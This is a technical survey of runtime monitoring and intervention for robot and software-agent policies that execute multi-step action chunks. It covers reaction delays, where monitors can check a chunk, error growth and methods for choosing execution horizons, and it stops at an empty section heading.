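# Runtime monitoring and intervention for policies that commit to multi-step action chunks

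## Action chunks and where an overseer can check them

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it works, so that a person or another program can step in before a mistake does harm. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that monitoring scales to larger systems than verification before deployment but gives weaker guarantees. In many robots and a growing number of software agents, one call to the model produces a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the machine carries out many of them before the model receives a new observation. An overseer therefore has to know when the model last received an observation, which actions it has already committed to, and how soon an intervention could take effect.

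### Policies and chunks

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose an action from an observation. For a robot arm, the observation usually consists of camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings. The action is nearly always a position, such as a target angle for each joint. The policy sends this target to the servos, feedback controllers that turn it into motor torque up to a thousand times a second (Zhang and Deng, 2026, in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*).

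A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy built on a large model already trained on images and text from the web. Developers train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs robot actions. Most recent VLA models have three to seven billion parameters (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*), and models of that size are slow. One call takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng, while the joints need a new target every 20 milliseconds or sooner. If each call produced one action, the robot would spend most of its time waiting. A chunk of actions covers half a second to two seconds of motion, which gives the model time to compute the next chunk.

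Action chunking in its current form dates from two 2023 papers. In *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023), the policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes only part of it before planning again. Executing eight steps worked best on most of the paper's tasks. A month later, *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar et al., 2023) presented Action Chunking with Transformers, taking the word "chunking" from psychology. Most VLA models for manipulation now predict action chunks, though most navigation models still predict one step at a time.

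Both papers give reasons for using chunks besides speed, and one is smoother motion. Chi and colleagues give the example of a robot that must push a block from the far side and can go around it to the left or the right. A policy that samples each action separately may choose left, then right a moment later, and jitter between the two. If the policy samples a whole chunk at once, it keeps to one side at least until the chunk ends.

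The other reason is compounding error. These policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike any demonstration, where its next prediction is a little worse, and the errors build up. Zhao and colleagues argued that longer chunks reduce the number of decisions that can go wrong. A ten-second task at 50 steps a second takes 500 decisions with single actions and five with chunks of 100. In their simulated tests, the average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, which they attributed partly to the robot no longer reacting to what happened.

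Not all of this explanation has held up. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated tasks and compared chunked execution with a "delayed" policy, which computes one action at every step but from an observation several steps old. The delayed policy did as well or better. They found that chunking does reduce compounding error, but that neither smoother commitment nor fewer decisions accounts for the gain. Part of the gain comes from predicting on older observations, because the image from ten steps earlier predicted human demonstrators' actions better than the current one did. Another part resembles the benefit of averaging several models, because a chunked policy learns many time offsets at once. A robot can therefore perform well without committing to a run of actions,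 but the delayed policy needs a model call at every step, which chunking avoids.

### Horizons, delay and the blind interval

Three numbers describe how a robot uses its chunks. The prediction horizon, H, is the number of actions in a chunk. The execution horizon, s, is the number the robot executes before switching to the next chunk. The inference delay, d, is the number of whole control steps that pass while the model computes a new chunk. The notation and the definition of d come from Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. Their two-armed robot ran at 50 Hz with H = 50 and d of about 6, and their baseline used s = 25. If the model runs on a remote server, d also includes network time. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) splits this delay into sending the observation, running the model and returning the actions.

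A chunk boundary is the moment when one chunk ends and the next begins. In synchronous execution, the robot carries out s actions, takes a new image, and stands still for d steps until the new chunk arrives. In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

For example, at a control rate of 50 Hz, each step lasts 20 milliseconds. With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 5, asynchronous execution runs as follows. At step 0, the robot sends an image to the model and keeps executing the previous chunk. At step 5, the new chunk arrives. Its first five actions were for steps that have already passed, so the robot drops them and starts with the sixth. At step 25, the robot sends another image. At step 30, it switches to the chunk computed from that image and never executes the last 20 actions of the old one. The two chunks may not join smoothly,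 a problem that Black and colleagues' real-time chunking method addresses.

*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that new camera images keep arriving while a chunk runs, but the policy does not use them until its next scheduled call. Carrying out planned actions without using new observations to change them is called open-loop execution. In closed-loop execution, the latest observation informs every action. If a disturbance occurs in the middle of a chunk, only the servos respond, by holding the commanded positions. Zhang and Deng note that a servo cannot distinguish an intended contact from an obstacle. It pushes harder as the error grows, until something yields or a limit trips.

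A high command rate can hide how seldom the robot makes a new decision. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a robot receiving 50 commands a second from a 50-action chunk is not making 50 new decisions a second; in the example, it makes two.

Suppose an object on the table starts to slide just after the image at step 0, so the chunk computed from that image is based on a still object. The image at step 25 is the first to show it moving, and the actions based on that image begin at step 30. The robot therefore doesn't respond for s + d = 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, in which time an object moving at 0.25 metres a second travels 15 centimetres.

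That is the worst case. An event just before an image gets an answer after d steps, and since events can come at any moment, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, treat the reaction time as spread evenly between the two extremes. Their formulas give these values for the example:

| Execution | Shortest reaction | Average reaction | Longest reaction | Object's travel in the longest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
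| Asynchronous | d = 5 steps (0.1 s) | d + s/2 = 17.5 steps (0.35 s) | s + d = 30 steps (0.6 s) | 15 cm |
| Synchronous | d = 5 steps (0.1 s) | 1.5d + s/2 = 20 steps (0.4 s) | s + 2d = 35 steps (0.7 s) | 17.5 cm |

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but it shortens the average reaction time here by only 0.05 seconds, because most of the wait comes from s. The obvious remedy is to shorten s. In asynchronous execution, s can go as low as d; any lower, and the next chunk would not be ready in time. With s = 5, the worst case falls to 10 steps, 0.2 seconds and 5 centimetres, but the model must be called ten times a second instead of twice. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, also found that shorter horizons do not always raise success. The alternative is to leave the policy's schedule alone and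 pass the images the policy does not use to another system.

### Four places for a check

A monitor is a component that scores a proposed or running chunk and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It can operate before the chunk starts, while the chunk runs, at the chunk boundary, or after the episode, which is the whole attempt at a task.

Before the chunk starts, all its actions are available as a list of numbers, and the robot has not executed any of them. A monitor can test them against joint limits or compare them with other chunks the policy might have produced from the same image. Rejecting a bad chunk at this stage only delays the robot. The check also takes time, which adds to d. If the robot waits for a check of 40 milliseconds, the worst case in the example grows from 30 steps to 32. No check at this stage can detect an object that starts to slide a moment later.

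A check during the chunk can catch a problem before the remaining actions run. Pan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how the camera's view should change after each action. Their monitor compares this prediction with the actual change and triggers only if the mismatch persists for several steps. The system then discards the remaining actions (truncation) and requests a new chunk from the policy based on a fresh observation (re-planning). If such a monitor needed three steps to detect the sliding object and the policy needed five more to re-plan, the robot would respond after 0.16 seconds and 4 centimetres of movement.

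During the five steps of re-planning, however, the robot has either no actions left, which *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* calls starvation, or only actions that the monitor has just flagged as stale. Someone has to choose between these two outcomes in advance. *Physical AI* adds that the alarm path needs its own limit on delay, because a monitor that is usually fast can still sometimes be slow.

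At the boundary, an overseer has a new image and two plans to compare. In the example, the old and new chunks both contain actions for steps 30 to 49. Black and colleagues illustrate how much two such plans can differ with an old chunk that passes above an obstacle and a new one that passes below it. It is hard to tell whether such a disagreement means that the scene has changed or that the policy had two good routes and switched between them. Checking at the boundary doesn't interrupt any motion, but the monitor has to wait about as long as the policy does.

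The boundaries between chunks suit checks on things that change slowly, such as whether the task is still making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a monitor for momentary inconsistencies in the policy's behaviour with one for task progress, and reports earlier and more reliable intervention than with either alone.

A check after the episode is too late to change that episode, but it can use the complete record. Engineers use it to set thresholds, find false alarms, and repair the policy or the monitor. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), for example, the monitor kept raising alarms for a simulated system that never left its safe region. The learned safety function that the monitor was checking was at fault, and retraining it removed the alarms.

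### Responses to an alarm

An alarm has no effect unless the system around the monitor responds to it. The choice of response is largely about what to do with the chunk's unexecuted actions.

| Response | What happens to the remaining actions | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The robot executes them as planned | A real failure runs on |
| Truncate | The controller discards them and the policy re-plans | An extra model call, and a pause or a jolt |
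| Correct | Another component rewrites some or all of them | The rewritten actions may be wrong in a new way |
| Slow or stop | The controller stretches them out in time, or cancels them and halts the robot | Lost time, and danger if the robot must keep moving to stay stable |
| Rewind | The robot drops them and retraces its path to an earlier state | Some events, such as a spill, do not reverse |
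| Hand over | A person takes control | The person's time, and the delay before they understand the situation |

Stopping is often safe for an arm fixed to a table. In the barrier-certificate experiments on a VLA model, an alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the joint brakes. But a robot that freezes while carrying a full cup at speed can spill it, and one that freezes while balancing on two legs can fall. Black and colleagues built simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks in which the controller commands forces, so "holding position" has no meaning.

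Any response to a false alarm also disrupts a run that would have succeeded. Suppose five runs in a hundred would fail, and a monitor catches four of them but also stops ten healthy runs. Ten of its fourteen alarms are then false. Whether the monitor is worth having depends on how harmful a stop is compared with a failure. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors by whether acting on their alarms lowers the expected cost of finishing the task, comparing alternative interventions at points throughout a run. Its method does not assume that the chance of recovery only falls during a run, so the earliest possible intervention need not be the best one.

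### The same problem in software

A software agent is a language model that operates programs through tool calls or by clicking and typing. When it issues several actions in one turn, they form an action batch, the counterpart of a robot's action chunk.

An agent might look at a screenshot of a flight-booking form and issue six actions: click the name field, type the name, click the date field, type the date, tick the box that accepts the terms, and press "Pay". Here H and s are both 6. Clicking the date field opens a calendar, which stays open and covers the tick box. The agent takes no new screenshot, so its fifth action selects a different day in the calendar and its sixth pays for the wrong flight.

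An overseer has the same four chances to check the agent's actions. Software engineers often put a guard at these points, a separate check that allows, blocks or changes an action before it takes effect. Before the batch starts, the guard can read all six actions and see that the last one spends money. Between actions, it can detect the calendar and cancel the rest of the batch. At the boundary, the agent's next screenshot shows the wrong date, but the payment has already gone through. Afterwards, the log shows what happened. The guard can also respond in the same ways as before. It can let the batch run, cut it short, correct the date, pause, go back a page, or ask the customer.

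A sliding object keeps moving while the monitor runs its check, but a booking form usually stays unchanged, so a guard can spend a full second between two clicks and lose little. Almost all the damage in the form example comes from one action, the payment. If the guard stops the batch after the fourth action, the agent can still fix the half-filled form, but stopping after the sixth does not undo the payment.

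## When it is safe to act without looking

A robot that executes a chunk without looking drifts from its planned path. A small error can fade, persist or grow while the remaining actions run, and how much it matters depends on which of these happens.

### How errors change between observations

Consider a system whose state is a single number x, such as a gripper's distance from its planned path. At each control step the next state is

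x′ = a·x + u + noise,

where u is the action, a is a fixed number, and the noise is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance v. If the controller computes its actions in advance, it cannot cancel disturbances that arrive later. Each step multiplies the earlier disturbances by a and adds a new one. After k steps, the variance of the gap between the planned and the actual state is

v(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2k−2)) = v(a^(2k) − 1)/(a² − 1),

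or simply kv when a = 1.

| a | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6v | 5.2v | 5.3v |
| 1 | 10v | 20v | 50v |
| 1.1 | 27v | 211v | about 66,000v |

With a = 0.9, the system pulls errors back towards zero, and 20 blind steps are barely worse than 10. With a = 1.1, the typical error is about 5 times the size of one disturbance after 10 steps and about 15 times after 20. Control theorists call a system open-loop stable if errors fade without feedback from the controller. A gripper held in place by its servos is roughly open-loop stable because it returns after a small knock, while a broom balanced on a palm is unstable.

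*TiPToP* (2026) describes a robot arm that plans a whole movement once and executes it without new observations. Its developers had to write their own controller to keep the gripper within 5 millimetres of the plan at high speed. They report that planning once is enough when the scene is still and the arm tracks accurately, and that it fails when objects move or a grasp slips.

### Why looking more often can make things worse

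A perfect controller only gains from looking. A learned policy that has strayed from the demonstrations may react wrongly to what it sees.

Suppose that a = 0.9, so errors fade if left alone, but that the policy responds to a deviation e with a mistaken push of 0.3e in the same direction. If the robot looks at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 each time. Now suppose the policy predicts a chunk in which the mistaken pushes die away, each 80% as large as the one before. The robot does not react to the deviation again until the chunk ends, and the system has time to pull it back. Ignoring noise, the deviation after 20 steps is:

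| Actions executed per look | Deviation after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38e |
| 5 | 3.6e |
| 10 | 1.15e |
| 20 | 0.45e |

In this example a chunk has to run for at least 11 steps before it shrinks the deviation at all.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a general version of this. Their result rests on several assumptions:

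- The system has no randomness, the policy sees its full state, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state.
- The system is open-loop stable. If two runs start apart or receive different actions, the effect of the difference is at most a constant C times its original size, and shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 at every step. The same C and ρ hold everywhere.
- No policy reacts abruptly: a small change in the state changes the action by at most L times as much.
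- The chunk contains the actions the policy would take inside some simulated world in which it is stable. This simulated world need not resemble the real one. (In the example, the fading pushes play this part.)

Under these assumptions, once chunks exceed a certain length, the robot's total error is at most a constant multiple of the policy's error on the expert's own states, however long the task lasts. This threshold has the form log(poly(L, C))/log(1/ρ), where "poly" is some polynomial, so it rises slowly with L and C but sharply as ρ approaches 1. Without chunking, a smooth policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, according to an earlier worst-case result by Simchowitz and colleagues.

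The threshold applies to the execution horizon s, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover a policy that predicts a long chunk but executes only its first action. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated tool-hanging task, where executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply while the prediction horizon mattered little. They attribute this to the low-level controller, which stabilizes an arm that follows position commands. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

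Lazzati and colleagues derived bounds that attribute less of the benefit to commitment itself. In smooth systems without randomness, a single-step policy's imitation error can compound over a task of T steps by a factor on the order of 2^T. With chunks of k steps, the factor is at most on the order of (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 10, these factors are roughly 10^30 and 2.6 × 10^10. Both are too large to be useful for predicting a real arm's behavior, and for position control the bounds drop to about T² and T²/k, or 10,000 and 1,000. But the delayed policy from their experiments has the same upper bound as the chunked one. On this account, the protection comes from acting on an earlier observation, which the policy's own mistakes have had less time to affect.

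### Measuring whether errors fade

These guarantees depend on stability constants that were assumed, not measured. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured error growth at thousands of states in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, ranging from lifting a block to opening a kitchen cabinet. At each state, Goyal added a random error only to the part of the first action that moves the gripper from place to place. The error was the same size as the trained policy's typical prediction error.

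In the open-loop arm, the simulated robot then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop arm, the policy re-planned at every step, both with and without the added error. Both runs used the same random draws, so that they differed only in the added error. Goyal fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. A state counted as stable if the fitted distance at least halved over the measurement window, and unstable if it at least doubled. If the change was smaller or too noisy, the state went into a middle class called the deadband.

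The open-loop results, as ranges across tasks and kinds of states, were:

| Measurement window | Stable | Deadband | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 0–5.5% | 67–96% | 3–31% |
| 8 steps | 0–6.8% | 14–54% | 40–85% |

Stable states are rare over both 8 and 24 steps, but the share of unstable states depends heavily on the length of the window. In human demonstrations of lifting a block, 70% of states were unstable over 8 steps and 21% over 24. The gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs usually grows quickly and then levels off.

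Early growth doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because their constant C allows a temporary rise. The levelling off is harder to reconcile with their assumption that the difference eventually dies away, although 24 steps may be too few to show a slow decline. Most of the measured states look more like a = 1 in the scalar model than a = 0.9. This would be expected where commands are relative movements, because a first movement that goes a centimetre too far leaves the arm a centimetre off for the rest of the chunk.

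Re-planning did not do much better, since only 3 to 88 states per task were stable in the closed-loop arm, against hundreds that were not. Cutting a chunk short would help most in states where an error grows under open-loop execution but shrinks under re-planning, and there were hardly any of these. More often, re-planning stopped the growth without reversing it. Goyal attributes this to training on demonstrations that contain few recoveries, and suggests that very short chunks could repeatedly expose the robot to the early phase of growth. The experiment added only one error at a time, so it does not settle whether they do, and it measured distances between runs, not task success.

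The rates varied a good deal from state to state within a task, so one execution horizon is unlikely to suit a whole task. Goyal trained a network to recognise unstable states from camera images and joint readings. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 on tasks with enough examples of both classes. The network was much worse at estimating how fast an error would grow.

### Commitment in place of memory

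Long commitments can also compensate for a policy's short memory, a benefit that has little to do with stability. Most robot policies see only the latest one or two images, while the people who demonstrate a task remember what they have just done. A demonstrator may pause over a drawer handle for half a second before pulling. A policy that sees two nearly identical images cannot tell how long it has been pausing, and may go on pausing. It avoids this problem if it commits to a chunk that contains both the rest of the pause and the pull.

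Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation on four simulated tasks. They trained policies that saw two images and predicted 15 actions, then varied s from 1 to 15. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate s. With demonstrations from a scripted expert that used no memory, success was highest at s = 1 and fell almost steadily as s increased. When they added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script in a furniture-assembly task, success again peaked at an intermediate s. In the failures at small s, the robot hovered over a table leg and repeatedly aligned itself without ever grasping it.

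Giving the policy more memory instead favored executing fewer actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with added pauses, policies that saw 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best two-image policy reached 90.6% while executing six actions at a time (s = 6). In two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, going from two images to eight lowered the best s from 8 to 2 and raised success.

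Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found a clear benefit from longer execution even when the expert used no memory. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50 or 100 demonstrations, and when Zeng and colleagues cut their own data to 100, the best s rose from 1 to 4 even with the memoryless expert. Compounding error seems to matter most when data are scarce, while missing memory remains a problem even with plenty of data. As the hovering robot illustrates, a monitor that keeps forcing a short-memory policy to re-plan can cause a failure that an uninterrupted chunk would have avoided.

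### When the outcome is random

The analyses by Zhang and Lazzati and their colleagues leave out randomness, which is where the case against commitment is strongest. Suppose a part comes out of a chute on the left or the right with equal probability, one step after the robot starts its chunk. A robot that looks can grab the part on the correct side every time. A robot that has already committed to "wait, then grab left" succeeds half the time. A robot that has committed to holding out a tray catches the part 80% of the time on either side. The tray is therefore the best blind plan, and its success rate is 20 percentage points lower than that of looking.

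A robot that learns from recordings may not learn to choose the tray. The demonstrator grabbed left only after seeing the part go left, so every recording of "wait, then grab left" ends in success. A learner that scores whole chunks by their recorded results estimates that this chunk succeeds 100% of the time, although it would succeed only 50% of the time if the robot executed it without looking. The learner therefore chooses it over the tray and does worse.

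Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, analyse this error for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards. They call recorded data open-loop consistent if replaying the same actions blind leads to nearly the same distribution of states as in the recordings. A number ε measures the largest discrepancy, from 0 for none to 1 for no overlap. If future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, and a chunk has H actions, the estimated value of copying the recorded chunks can be wrong by at most

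γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ε)γ^H)).

With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a 1% discrepancy allows an error of about 9% of the highest possible value, and a 10% discrepancy allows 53%. Li and colleagues also constructed environments in which the error equals the bound.

This bound covers a policy that copies the recorded mix of chunks. A policy that picks the highest-scoring chunk can do much worse, because it favors chunks whose scores are too high. If the part jumps out of the back of the chute once in a hundred times and the demonstrator catches it there, "wait, then grab at the back" also succeeds every time it appears in the recordings. Such cases are rare enough to leave the average discrepancy small, yet the robot may choose that chunk and fail 99 times in 100. Ruling this out requires the discrepancy to be small for every recorded chunk separately.

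One remedy is to learn values over long chunks but execute short ones. In simulated tests with values learned over 25 steps, a robot arm rearranging three cubes succeeded 98% of the time when it executed five actions between observations, and 76% when it executed one. An earlier method that executed all 25 succeeded 21% of the time. In a maze task with a simulated humanoid, the success rates were 51% for five actions, 92% for one and 0% for all 25. Committing to all 25 actions does not explain the whole gap, because a policy that must output 25 actions at once is also harder to train.

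### Breaking off a course of action

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), Sutton, Precup and Singh proved a classic reinforcement learning result about when to stop a course of action. They study options, which are courses of action with their own stopping rules. A chunk is a simple option that stops after s steps.

While an option is running, the system can compare the expected value of continuing it and then behaving as usual with the expected value of choosing again now. According to the interruption theorem, stopping the option whenever choosing again has the higher value does not lower the system's expected value from any starting state, and strictly raises it from any state that has some chance of leading to such a stop. This is because a single interruption replaces a lower expected value with a higher one, and allowing more interruptions later can only add to the gain.

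In the chute example, a robot on its way to the left sees the part come out on the right. Continuing is worth 0 and choosing again is worth 1, so it should stop. With this rule, its success rate rises from 50% to 100%. The guarantee concerns the average, and a particular run can still turn out worse for having been interrupted. It also holds only under conditions that robots rarely meet:

- **Correct values.** A monitor has estimates, and it compares them repeatedly. If noise produces a false stop 5% of the time at each step, independently, a 25-step chunk has a 72% chance of at least one.
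- **Free switching.** If stopping and restarting costs as much as 0.3 of a success, a robot already holding out the tray should keep holding it, since 0.8 is better than 1 − 0.3.
- **No delay.** If the part hits the floor after three steps and re-planning takes five, choosing again is worth nothing. Even without such a deadline, five steps of waiting in the scalar system with a = 1.1 let the error variance reach 7.6v before a new action can take effect.

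The theorem also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the choice. For the short-memory robot hovering over the table leg, choosing again is worth less than it seems, because the policy loses track of its progress each time. The theorem still holds if one uses the true, lower value of choosing again. A monitor that assumes the policy can restart competently will interrupt too often.

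### Scheduling the next look or waiting for a trigger

Control engineers faced a similar choice long before action chunks, mainly in networks where every measurement or command uses battery power and bandwidth. The simplest scheme is to measure at fixed intervals, as a robot with a constant s does. *Machine Learning in Event-Triggered Control* (2020) contrasts two alternatives. In event-triggered control, a sensor monitors the system continuously and the controller acts when a condition is met, such as the error passing a limit. In self-triggered control, the controller uses a model and the current measurement to calculate when to measure next. Methods that pick s at the start of each chunk are self-triggered, while a monitor that truncates a running chunk is event-triggered.

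Suppose the error variance in the scalar system must stay below 10v. If a is known to be 1.1, a self-triggered controller can wait five steps before looking, because a sixth would bring the variance to 10.2v. If a is known to be 0.9, the variance always stays below 10v, so this limit never requires a look. If a is known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the controller has to plan for 1.1 and look every five steps, which is usually unnecessary. An event-triggered controller monitors the actual error and doesn't intervene while it is small. If someone bumps the robot at the second step, the event-triggered controller can respond at once, whereas the self-triggered controller doesn't detect the bump until the fifth.

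Self-triggering usually requires a cautious schedule. *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018) explains that knowing the time of the next look makes it possible to schedule computing and communication, but that conservative estimates of that time lead to more updates than event-triggering needs. *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control* (2010) treats self-triggering as the alternative for systems where continuous monitoring is impractical, and notes that engineers may prefer event-triggering for its robustness.

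Triggers can also fire too often. In theory, an event-triggered controller can require infinitely many updates in a finite time, a problem called Zeno behaviour. One remedy in *Machine Learning in Event-Triggered Control* is to enforce a minimum time between updates and check for events only after it has passed. For a robot that loses track of its progress whenever it re-plans, this minimum would also protect part of each chunk from interruption, but the robot would not respond to an emergency during that time.

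## Choosing in advance how many actions to execute

Most systems use the same s for every chunk, and developers find it by trial and error. The best value varies widely between tasks. *PACE* (Nie, Li et al., 2026) tried every s from 1 to 50 on simulated two-armed tasks. The best value was 8 for stacking two bowls and 37 for emptying a small bin into a big one. On a bell-pressing task, success peaked near s = 6, dropped by almost 40 percentage points near 25, and peaked again near 35.

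Wang and colleagues give a simple model of why executing an intermediate number of actions often works best. Suppose each switch between chunks adds a penalty c, and executing s actions without new observations adds a penalty k·s·log s. Over a task of L actions, the total is about (L/s)·c + L·k·log s, which is smallest at s = c/k. The best s is therefore larger when chunks join badly and smaller when predictions go wrong quickly. Both penalties change during a task, since reaching across an empty table tolerates more error than gripping a mug handle does.

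Several recent methods therefore choose s separately for each chunk, before any of it runs. None of these self-triggered methods has a bound on error growth that it could use to calculate a safe interval.

The timing of each look may matter as well as the average interval between looks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Replan?*, kept s at 50 and varied only the length of the first chunk, which shifts every later boundary. Averaged over 50 simulated tasks, success was 93.65% with the best shift for each task and 82.50% with the worst. Much of this 11-point gap may be due to chance. If each shift had 100 trials, as in their other tests on these tasks, the best and worst of 50 equally good shifts would differ by about 14 points by chance alone at a success rate of 88%. Nie and colleagues have firmer evidence that timing matters. On six tasks, their method beat a fixed s equal to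 its own average by 1.6 to 10.6 points.

### Disagreement among sampled chunks

Many policies generate a chunk from random noise, so repeated calls on the same image produce different chunks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the spread among these samples to choose s:

1. From one observation, the policy generates 20 chunks in parallel.
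2. For each future step, the method computes an entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread. Movement and rotation each contribute ½ log[(2πe)³ det Σ], where Σ is the covariance of the 20 samples. The gripper contributes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples that open or close it.
3. For each prefix length h, the method averages the summed entropies over the first h steps.
4. It sets s to the h after which this average rises most. If that prefix would barely move the arm, it takes a longer one.

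Suppose a chunk of eight actions has entropies of 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The running averages are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.8, 2.3, 2.7 and 3. The largest rise comes after the fourth action, so s = 4.

The rise after h steps equals the next step's entropy minus the running average, divided by h + 1, so a jump at step 20 counts a quarter as much as an equal jump at step 5. Adding the same entropy to every step leaves s unchanged, so the method finds where uncertainty rises within a chunk but does not shorten s for a chunk that is equally uncertain throughout.

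Adaptive Action Chunking needs only a policy that can produce varied samples, not access to the model's internals. Running the samples as one batch limits the added time, and Liang and colleagues measured an increase from 83 to 106 milliseconds per call. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase from 68 to 583 milliseconds for another implementation on a different processor.

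Liang and colleagues tested the method with GR00T N1.5, a VLA model from Nvidia, on the 24 simulated kitchen tasks of the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded in 62.0% of trials, compared with 59.7% for the default s = 16 and 61.2% for s = 8, the best of five fixed values. With 2,400 trials per method, chance could easily produce the 0.8-point lead over s = 8. Per-task results in the supplement to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* imply that choosing the best of the five values separately for each task would have given 64.8%, though choosing them after seeing the results inflates that figure somewhat. The adaptive method beat the best fixed value on five of the 24 tasks. On a real arm, it raised average success from 67% to 82%, but it was compared only with the default.

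### Signals from inside the policy

Samples can disagree even when the robot is not about to make a mistake. For example, if the task is to put two coffee pots on a stove, half the samples may start with the left pot and half with the right. Entropy is then high, even though each chunk may be good.

Ben-Ami and colleagues avoid this by measuring uncertainty around the one chunk that the robot will execute. Their method, DUAC, applies to policies that use flow matching. Such a policy starts from noise and repeatedly moves it in the direction given by a learned velocity field until it becomes a chunk. DUAC examines the field when the chunk is 90% formed (τ = 0.9) and computes for each action i

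U_i = ((1 − τ)²/τ) · (D + (1 − τ)·tr J_i),

where D is how many numbers make up an action. The term tr J_i describes whether slightly different versions of the unfinished action are flowing together or apart. For an action of seven numbers, tr J_i = −70 means that all nearby versions end at the same action, and U_i is 0. If tr J_i = 0, U_i is 0.078. DUAC then applies the rule from Adaptive Action Chunking, with U_i in place of the entropy.

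This takes one chunk and 40 random probes of the velocity field. Each call takes 204 milliseconds, three times the usual 68, and the overseer must be able to differentiate through the model. On the coffee-pot task, DUAC and Adaptive Action Chunking both succeeded 75% of the time, but DUAC used 49 policy calls per attempt, compared with 58 for Adaptive Action Chunking. On RoboCasa, with the VLA model π0.5, DUAC succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 51.8% for s = 25, the better of two fixed values. This difference, too, could be due to chance.

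In AutoHorizon, Wang and colleagues use attention, the weights that set how much each position in a transformer draws on the others. They observed that all the actions in a chunk attend to the same parts of the image, which go out of date as the robot moves. Actions also attend strongly to the chunk's first and last actions, and this attention drops sharply with distance. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as the limit of reliable prediction.

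To choose how many actions to execute, AutoHorizon averages the attention weights among the chunk's H actions into an H × H table. For each action's row, it computes the average position that the action attends to, and it sets aside the tenth of rows with the most diffuse attention. It then finds the first remaining row where the average position advances by less than 0.3 from the row before, and sets s to that position, rounded down, plus one. The method repeats the search from the end of the chunk. If the stretches found from the two ends together cover all H actions, the robot executes the whole chunk.

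AutoHorizon needs the attention weights but no extra samples. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured its overhead at about 40 milliseconds on a 253-millisecond call in *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). They also object that attention patterns do not directly show whether a robot can physically carry out the actions without new observations.

Wang and colleagues compared AutoHorizon with a demanding baseline, the best fixed s found by search for each group of tasks. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated single-arm tasks in four suites, AutoHorizon beat this baseline by 0.1 to 0.5 points with chunks of 50 actions, but repeated runs varied by about one point. On three real pick-and-place tasks, the largest gain in a score for completed stages was from 81.5 to 92.0, but each setting had only ten trials and the scores varied widely.

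*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) instead uses the attention from actions to the observation. It ends the prefix where this attention is almost uniform and its entropy has levelled off. In offline tests, the policy's prediction error rose sharply as the entropy approached its maximum.

*ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check against the robot's recent motion, because a chunk can be internally consistent but not fit what the robot was just doing. For each candidate prefix, the method measures how much the share of rapid variation changes while the policy generates the chunk. It also joins the prefix to the actions just executed and measures how uneven the speed would be. It favors lengths that scored well earlier in the episode, with older scores gradually counting for less. In 1,600 simulated episodes with s fixed at 50, the robot failed 50.2% of the time when both measures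 were in the better half and 97.4% when both were in the worse half.

ChunkTrust needs a record of the generation process and adds at most 3.5 milliseconds per call. With five candidate lengths, successful episodes on four tasks averaged 8.4 calls instead of 4.2. Across 50 tasks, ChunkTrust raised π0.5's success rate from 56.7% with default execution to 63.5%.

### The shape of the motion

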